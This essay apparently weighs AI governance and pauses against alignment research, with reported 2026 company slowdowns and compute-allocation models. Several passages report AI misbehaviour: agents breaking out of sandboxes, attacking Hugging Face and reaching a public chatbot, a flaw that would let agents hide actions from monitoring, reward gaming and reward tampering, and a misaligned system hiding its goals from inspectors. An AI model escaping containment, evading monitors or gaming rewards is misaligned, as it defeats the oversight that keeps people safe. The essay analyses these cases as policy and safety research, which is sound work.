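### What rules can do besides delay

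Governance can do more than the first premise, that rules don't supply a safety method, implies. Governments can fund alignment research and require companies to do it. Total transparency would let outside researchers study frontier training methods, which might advance safety research faster than a larger budget would. Most of the seven areas covered by Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations have little to do with slowing AI down. One, for example, is technology to help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI.

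For some dangers, governance can be most of the solution. A rule that denies the public access to a model that can design a disease can work even if nobody knows how to align superintelligence. Governments could also try to steer companies towards systems that lack the dangerous combination of generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith reports that Aguirre (2025) hopes such "tool AI" could provide many of the benefits people want from superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks companies would lose more than Aguirre expects by giving up the other systems, and he doubts the restriction could be permanent.

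For superintelligence, though, even the strictest rule depends on technical knowledge. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to take the next dangerous step until a neutral body had approved its safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe. Aviation regulators similarly certify aircraft without building any themselves. Carlsmith's rule would give companies a strong reason to look for a safety method, but the regulator must still be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

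Kokotajlo explains that proving an AI system is safe is difficult because a misaligned system that understands its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so inspectors couldn't rely on tests to reveal the failure. Until researchers found a reliable way to check, a regulator would have to approve some systems without knowing whether they were safe or reject every application, and a law requiring proof of safety would in effect ban them all.

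Approval is even harder between rival countries. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new system, and the safety case includes the country's most valuable algorithms. If some inspectors work for China, the algorithms may leak to China's hidden projects, and the leak would also make any cap on computing power ineffective sooner. A treaty that stops all development avoids this problem but provides no way to resume when a safe method exists.

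So the first premise is true only in a narrow sense. Governance can fund, compel and speed up the search for a method, but somebody still has to do the research, and it may fail. People sometimes forget this. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem.

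### A prohibition that has lasted fifty years

The strongest evidence against the second premise is that some bans have lasted for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, has been in force since 1975. It has survived the end of the Cold War, many changes of government and major advances in biology, and no country openly claims a right to these weapons.

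The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force, but not every member has complied with it. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme at many sites for years. Carlsmith attributes this partly to the lack of effective verification. The ban made biological weapons shameful and perhaps rarer, but it didn't reliably stop a powerful government from building them.

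AI lacks several conditions that helped the Biological Weapons Convention last. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, and the countries best able to build them already had nuclear weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, so the United States had little left to give up. Advanced AI is worth enormous sums to companies and could give armies a decisive advantage. A dangerous system may also look like a highly desirable product until it fails.

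Cheating could also do more harm with AI. The world survived the Soviet programme, dangerous as it was, but it might not survive even one secret AI project that built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

A ban on dangerous AI training should be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons, as long as that training needs large data centres. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a city and contains chips from a handful of factories, while a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Better algorithms gradually remove this advantage, so an AI ban is likely to be easiest to verify in its early years.

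The case weakens the claim that every restraint decays. Norms can get stronger with age, and inspectorates can improve as they gain experience. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about bans within a single country, where the police can enforce them, and notes that governments already outlaw some biological and chemical weapons research. But a limit on computing power probably does weaken over time, unless governments can also restrain progress in algorithms.

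### What happens when a restraint fails

The third premise, that the danger returns, may understate the danger. If chip production continued during the agreement, developers would resume the race with more computing power than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo expects ten or even a hundred times as much, so the dangerous stages would go by faster and developers would have less time to notice mistakes.

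His group therefore wants to make the build-up reversible. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed if the agreement collapsed. Both sides would then have roughly the computing power they started with. The proposals are ingenious, but a government might hesitate to give its main rival control over its most valuable infrastructure.

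A treaty could also ban the production of advanced chips, or require the destruction of many that exist. That would leave fewer chips for an AI race, but it would also forgo the benefits AI could bring in the meantime. Kokotajlo's main plan would keep those benefits by letting AI improve to the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then pausing there.

In other respects the world would probably be safer than before. Even without a complete method, researchers would have partial results, and governments would have experience of inspections and better defences against engineered diseases. Another agreement might also replace the failed one. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers standards that apply at every new level of capability and that officials can adjust when unapproved projects start catching up.

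Delay also has value even if the danger later returns in full. A restraint that lasted fifty years and then failed would have let most of today's population live out their natural lives. Someone who cares mainly about those people might count that as a large success, but to someone more concerned with future generations, the restraint would only have postponed the catastrophe.

### What MIRI wants to do with the time

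MIRI spent most of its history on technical research and turned in 2024 to campaigning for a halt, but its leaders' plan still requires someone to solve alignment. According to a 2024 post quoted by Carlsmith, they think "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They want people to use the halt to increase human intelligence, and then to have the enhanced people solve alignment.

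Yudkowsky and Soares believe the problem is too hard even for today's greatest geniuses. If so, neither hiring more researchers nor delaying by a year or two would help much. They answer the objection that a worldwide halt is unrealistic by pointing to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. They argue that a threat to everyone alive would justify at least as much effort.

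Their plan would take a long time. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop it, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. Another route is to copy a human brain into software, which could run faster than a biological one. Carlsmith thinks this is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. AI could speed up the work, but MIRI's halt would limit which AI systems scientists could use.

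In the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, a reader argued that the obvious use for the 25 or more years Plan S would provide was to enhance human intelligence. The reader thought that if everyone's IQ were about 45 points higher, humanity would probably have options that nobody can see today. On this view, humanity is now like someone too drunk or tired to make an irreversible decision. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, and that a few very intelligent people might just build superintelligence faster. Carlsmith adds that enhanced humans could seek power.

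MIRI therefore accepts that a halt isn't enough, and disagrees with Carlsmith mainly about which research should follow it. The second premise is a bigger problem for MIRI's plan than for his. If the work takes 30 years, an agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 74% chance of lasting long enough, while one with a 5% yearly chance of collapsing has a 21% chance. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research because he doubts that restraint will last for decades.

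Some campaigners give less thought to what happens after companies stop. A commenter replying to the EA Forum writer sammyboiz saw no realistic prospect of solving alignment before companies built superintelligence, and no chance that they would stop voluntarily. The commenter concluded that the only realistic option was to stop them through social, moral, financial and government pressure. This is a reason to begin with restraint, but it leaves open how the pressure could continue for as long as the technology remained dangerous.

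### If nobody can ever control superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the control problem has no solution. If he is right, research can't end the danger, and permanent restraint is the only protection. Tamlyn Hunt summarises his case in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. People can't fully explain how today's AI systems work or predict what they will do, and both tasks will get harder as the systems become more capable. Any safety method will therefore be probabilistic. Hunt thinks a superintelligence would exploit any gap, and that research into imperfect methods therefore only encourages companies to build more dangerous systems.

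Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough. How good a method has to be depends on how the technology develops. People fly in aircraft that engineers cannot prove will never crash. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody could learn from human extinction the way investigators learn from a plane crash, but it shows that a lack of certainty doesn't make a technology uncontrollable.

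Proving that nobody can verify every possible AI system also wouldn't prove that nobody can build a verifiable one. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. The AI Futures Project hopes researchers can eventually replace current systems with more mathematical ones and prove things about their behaviour. Nobody knows how to do this for a highly capable system, but Yampolskiy's argument from the opacity of today's AI doesn't rule it out.

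Yampolskiy sees some value in research and told Hunt that it might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Both changes double the odds, but only an extra percentage point would improve the chance of survival enough to matter. Their disagreement about whether to fund research is therefore about how close to impossible the problem is, and neither man offers a calculation.

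Hunt proposes a global pause during a collective debate about safety. A pause would not be enough if the problem had no solution, since companies would face the same danger when the debate ended. Restraint can also fail. Anyone who rejects a safety method because it might fail once in a century has to apply the same standard to a treaty, and no arms control treaty has come close to meeting it.

A permanent ban is mathematically possible. If its chance of failure were 1% a year in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the yearly chances would add up to about 0.2 over all future time, and the ban would have roughly an 82% chance of lasting forever. To achieve this, governments would have to keep strengthening the ban while better algorithms and chips made it easier to break. If the yearly chance of failure stopped falling at any level above zero, the ban would eventually fail.

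### A race between research and collapse

Suppose that, during a restraint, researchers find a reliable safety method at a constant yearly rate a, and the restraint fails at a constant yearly rate r. The chance that the method comes first is

a / (a + r)

If a is 5% and r is 3%, the chance is about 63%. If nobody does any research that could produce a method, a is zero, and so is the chance of success, however strong the restraint. A restraint can hold for years, perhaps decades, but is unlikely to hold forever, so a plan to deal with superintelligence needs some way to end the danger before the restraint fails. That could come from alignment research by people or AI systems, or from the enhanced researchers that MIRI hopes for.

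Doubling a to 10% or halving r to 1.5% would raise the chance of success to 77%, so the formula doesn't support the stronger claim that governance matters less than research. In practice, r would probably rise as algorithms improved, which makes an early method more valuable than the formula implies. But weak restraint also makes research much less likely to succeed in time. With a at 5% and r at 30%, which is optimistic for one country halting alone, the chance would be only 14%.

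## What slowdowns have bought so far

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

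No leading laboratory followed the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk founded an AI company that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but was doing other things on top of GPT-4. So a company could meet the letter's main request and still improve its systems. The letter may have helped to interest governments in catastrophic risk, but it didn't measurably slow AI development.

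### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Later in 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, the least careful developers might set the pace. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

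A leading company can't gain more time by pausing than the length of its lead, which is a reasonable objection to a long pause by one company. But Anthropic's old pledge had told everyone in advance what would make it stop. No public record shows that the pledge ever halted a training run. Anthropic slowed its work several times in the months after withdrawing the pledge, so a company can pause without one. In that case, though, the company decides when to start, what to stop and when to finish.

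### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted parts of their training and testing during the year. The companies made all these decisions themselves, although several followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training tasks | About a month | Repairing tasks that rewarded cheating |
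| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, July–August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Security, smaller tests, evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, July–August | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Monitoring and stronger isolation |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Finding and fixing security flaws |
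| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

OpenAI's summer pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems by itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described isolating its research environments from the internet, extending its monitoring and applying its alignment methods at more stages of training. Smaller training runs continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that run would otherwise have been under way from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the pause delayed it by about five and a half weeks.

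OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments before its other paused work, so for a few weeks the slowdown favoured safety research over capabilities. People who want to buy time hope slowdowns will have this effect.

The September pause began after an agent in a training run got through a gap in network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the pause did not affect ChatGPT or its other public services, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Qianlong. During the pause, which ended on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training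 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

One of those flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, so the pause made some people outside OpenAI safer too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that, in an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

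Anthropic's slowdowns began before any of the break-ins became public. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started gaming its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. By spring, its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. They spent about a month of the freeze rebuilding the system and removed more than 10% of the tasks in use until they had fixed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both episodes.

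Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer, before Anthropic knew about the break-ins, although some press reports presented the changes as a response to the summer's incidents.

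Once it knew, it stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a detector that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model to January and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by then. Smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). The delay is hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts.

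The blogger still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This disclosure under securities law is therefore better evidence of the delay than any law about AI provides.

### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. The four-month delay was longer than any of the training pauses and gave defenders time to prepare for a model that was good at breaking into computers, but it applied only to the release.

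On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause that ends on schedule, because OpenAI gave up a finished product, but it doesn't show that the models after GPT-6.1 will arrive later.

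The cancelled release also raises doubts about how long safety improvements last. At the start of September, OpenAI called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Within a month, the next version did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Gan's policy of learning first and developing later depends on safety knowledge carrying over from one model to the next, and at least some of it apparently did not carry over in this case.

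### Why a two-week pause is not a two-week delay

Companies advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built, by pretraining new models, improving old ones with reinforcement learning, searching for better algorithms and building data centres. They do all of these at the same time, so stopping one delays the next model only if the others can't proceed without it.

Suppose a new model needs a pretraining run that will finish in eight weeks and a set of training tasks that will take five weeks to prepare. The tasks have three weeks of slack, so a two-week pause in preparing them would not delay the model, and a four-week pause would delay it by one week.

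Even when a pause delays the next model, the company can make up some of the time. Suppose a run that would have taken 100 days starts six weeks late, and that every eight months better algorithms halve the computing power it needs, as Ho and colleagues estimate. After six weeks of continued research, the run needs about 11% less computing power, so it takes 89 days on the same chips and recovers 11 of the 42 days. New chips that arrive during the wait would recover more.

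Lifland's group expects Anthropic's six-week delay to gain two or three days, an estimate that accounts for research continuing during the delay. At the same ratio, a two-week pause would gain a day or less. This is only a rough indication of scale, because reinforcement learning differs from pretraining and nobody has published a similar estimate for OpenAI's pauses.

A pause also gains little if rivals carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in the summer of 2026, which limited this problem. But they had no agreement to do so, and Google and others were not obliged to join them.

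A pause can also delay work for longer than its official length. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to generate their outputs. With a fixed number of chips, those models would be able to generate about a sixth less output. A restriction like that outlasts the pause and might eventually slow the company more than the two weeks did.

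### A rough check against capability scores

Progress in the best models has not slowed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests into one scale. A slowdown would be expected if the pauses had delayed the frontier substantially. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024.

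This rules out a delay of many months, but not one of a few weeks. At the usual pace, scores rise 0.5 to 0.6 points in two weeks. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in another, a difference nearly as large as two weeks of progress.

The scores also come too early and from too few models. Much of Astra's development came before the summer pauses. A score from early September can't reflect OpenAI's second pause, the cancelled release or Anthropic's delay. The index also doesn't cover models that companies keep to themselves.

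The index also doesn't show what would have happened without the pauses. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI was speeding up research across the industry, the score might have risen faster in 2026 had nobody paused. A steady trend would then be equally consistent with pauses that slowed progress and pauses that made no difference.

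### What the law can delay

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. That could delay a release in Europe, and a company might prefer to delay it everywhere. But these powers mainly cover what companies sell in Europe, so they are poorly suited to stopping a training run in Texas. None of the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic came from an order under the Act.

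State laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure, planning and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models at release and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine companies that break these rules, but SB 53 does not let it refuse permission for a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on safety plans and incident reports.

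Laws like these could still cause some delay, because a company that has to describe its safety tests has a reason to run them. Mowshowitz doubts that disclosure alone will have much effect. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, and he worries that a less scrupulous company could easily satisfy the law without changing what it does.

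The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Auditors might find a reason for a company to pause, but the accord leaves that decision to the company.

Export controls, an older kind of law, did take frontier models out of use. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied them to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

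Those 19 days show that a government can restrict a frontier model overnight, but they did little for safety research. The order limited who could use two finished models and required no safety work before access was restored. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

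Some proposals would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. It would make an emergency stop possible but would not set conditions for using it. Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes a power the state laws lack, to block training and internal use as well as releases. He was still asking for it at the end of November.

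### How much time, and how much research

No AI law has demonstrably delayed the development of a frontier system. The export controls delayed access to two models by 19 days. It is impossible to tell how much safety testing companies did because of disclosure rules and how much they would have done anyway.

Companies have gained somewhat more time. OpenAI's hold on its largest run and its September pause totaled 50 days. That is an upper limit on how much they delayed its best models, because other research continued through most of that time. Anthropic's pretraining delay adds six weeks to its own schedule but perhaps only days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. A fair guess for the frontier as a whole is a delay of between a few days and a few weeks.

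Moving staff may have improved safety more than the delay did. McAleese puts the number of technical safety researchers in 2025 at about 600, so a delay of two or three days gives the field three to five extra person-years of work. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and is moving more than 100 others. If that comes to 150 people, they will do about 17 person-years of work in six weeks. If they stay, they will add the equivalent of a quarter of the researchers McAleese counted, although many will work on security rather than alignment research.

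Companies spent most of the time they gained from slowdowns in 2026 on sandboxes, network filters and alarms. These measures are worth having because they make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage. But they don't correct the misalignment, and a much more capable system might get past them.

Some of the work concerned alignment itself. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or made it easy, to see what would happen. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same cyber simulations. This is evidence that careless training can produce dangerous behaviour, and it supports the decision to spend a month repairing training tasks. Anthropic has also added a hacking test with no legitimate solution, to see whether a model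 goes outside its limits when it can't succeed within them.

OpenAI told reporters that it was giving more computing power to research on how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, some of them on pretraining, so a two-week pause can't have produced most of the improvement.

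Neither company has published how much time or computing power alignment researchers gained from the pauses. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic ran one substantial experiment and that both companies report changes to their training and tests. Nobody has shown that the companies needed a slowdown to do this work.

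## How the choice differs for a laboratory, a government, a donor and a worker

A company that wants more safety research can reassign computing power from its customers without slowing down. A donor has no computing power to reassign, and a government, unlike either of them, can make rules binding. The best division of resources between alignment research and governance therefore depends partly on who is choosing.

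### A laboratory

An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator that wants more safety research should take the computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan starts from the full-speed scenario in Gan's work on ceilings and deadlines, in which 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

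If a laboratory takes computing power for safety research from its customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress. Safety researchers then have longer to work before each new level of capability, but people also use the existing models for longer while they wait for better ones. This second option is therefore a mild form of pacing as well as a source of computing power for safety research.

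Gan measures both by the services customers lose and, in the main comparison, lets them lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months of development. The value of the service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so if the customers' share of computing power falls from 45% to 35.2%, they keep 78% of their computing power and about 88% of the value. Safety research's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

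Making the same sacrifice early reduces the risk more, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead and customers lose less while models are weak and computing power is limited. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and drops back to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, with no delay and no extra loss to customers. If the full-speed risk were 25%, a schedule of this kind would reduce it to 14%.

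Whether capability research should contribute as well depends on how much of the computing power freed when development ends can go to customers. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95%, so every month of delay keeps them waiting for a large improvement. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less by waiting. Taking computing power for extra safety research from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if their share would end up above 63.5%, and more harm if it would end up below that.

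| Customers' share after development | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The threshold depends heavily on how computing power is split at the start. If capability research begins with more than 64%, a laboratory gives up less by taking computing power for safety from that research than from customers, however much customers could use later. Gan reports, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, Anthropic should slow its capability work to make room for extra safety work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be under 64%.

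The answer also depends on how quickly the value of extra service to customers falls, a rate Gan assumed rather than measured. If a fourth root replaces the square root, the threshold rises to 240%. Customers' share can never exceed 100%, so capability research should then always contribute.

At the 11.5% limit, letting the regulator slow capability research improves the best schedule by less than one percentage point. If customers give up 69% of their services instead, letting the regulator do so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 21%, even when they can use all the computing power freed later. In this model, a company making a modest effort can get nearly all the benefit from safety research alone, while one making a drastic effort should also slow capability research. But Gan includes competition only as a 12-month limit on delay. A real company that rationed its services would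 lose some customers and some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Promises of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, and created the Superalignment team to work on it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker report that the team got 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

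One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) reports that in August of that year Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". That category is much broader than research on superintelligence.

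The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of today's total will be 5% of the total in a year and less than 0.1% in four years.

Kahn's sources thought that when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left, the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share of the chips. One of them said the shortage had begun earlier. Technical research can depend on governance inside a company too. The researchers had a technical programme and a public promise, but no rule obliged executives to give them the chips.

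In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's starting split, the two kinds of research together use 55% of computing power. A third of that is about 18% of the total, close to OpenAI's fifth. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026, so it would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third.

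In Gan's model, safety research has diminishing returns, so raising its share from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by only 50%.

An outside auditor would have trouble checking commitments like these. Cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but an experiment on making a model follow instructions might count as safety research or as product development. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that the company's 6% figure came from rough labels.

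A laboratory owns the models and the chips, so it has a strong case for funding alignment research. It also has a strong case for slowing down when its own systems are unsafe, but it can't force its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's chief scientist made this distinction in an essay on the company's website, writing that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary but that "broader interventions are required".

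### A government

Only governments can intervene in ways that companies have to accept. The White House accord is voluntary, though Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't specify any computing power for safety research.

Governments can also spend on a scale that no donor can match. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it.

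How much a government should spend depends on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if the government gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion, 1% is about $300 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026.

For a government, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify a large programme. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's chance of death by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100 per person, or $34 billion for 340 million Americans. A programme that spent $1 billion a year for twenty years would cost $20 billion, well below that benefit. But nobody could measure a change that small, so the government would have to rely on judgment about whether the programme had achieved it.

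The total also doesn't settle how to divide the money. In a Stanford article, Gilson (2026) describes the two disasters Jones has in mind. Somebody could use AI to make a virus that could kill everyone, or a superhuman AI could itself wipe out humanity. Alignment research mainly defends against the second. Governments would do better to guard against the first by controlling access to dangerous models and investing in biosecurity.

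Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They advise against basing the case on the value of all future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand.

Public funding for alignment research is tiny compared with these sums. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Its first 60 grants would average at most £450,000 each. One per cent of British GDP is about £30 billion a year, roughly a thousand times the entire fund. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the risk, and the British government also spends money on AI safety outside this fund, but neither fact comes close to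 explaining such a large difference.

For a government, technical alignment research and AI governance compete less for money than for political attention. Ministers can easily increase a research grant in the budget, while a law that limits AI development may take months of negotiation and anger a powerful industry. Since other people can fund research, ministers should probably spend most of their attention on legislation, which only a government can pass. A tax on AI chips, a possibility Jones raises, could make capability research more expensive and raise money for safety.

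### A donor

Donors have to decide when to spend as well as what to spend on. Coefficient Giving has two main reasons for spending sooner. Its staff think AI may transform the world within a few years, and they expect much more money to come from other donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and those that grow now will be able to use the later money well. The foundation therefore thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

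The foundation has also shortened its investigations. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Deciding that fast will probably produce more bad grants, which is easier to justify if only a few years are left.

The philosopher Toby Ord considered the timing of work in an earlier essay for the Future of Humanity Institute. A survey of experts at the time put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. Research done decades in advance may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or solve something that others would have solved anyway, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. He thought it plausible that specific research done when he wrote had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

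Other work is more valuable early. Training people improves all their later work, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Political influence is also worth building early, because people can use it for whatever turns out to matter. Research that has to happen in a long sequence needs an early start too, though Ord was unsure how early. He advised building up people and influence first and doing most of the specialised research later. The same reasoning supports moving money from recruitment to direct work as the danger gets closer.

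Ord later added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct work early. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives soon, after 1,000 person-years of research, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after 10,000. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person-year is worth ten times as much in the early case. Work done now helps in both cases, while later work helps only if AI arrives late, so a person-year now is worth 3.5 times as much as one later, before any discount for nearsightedness.

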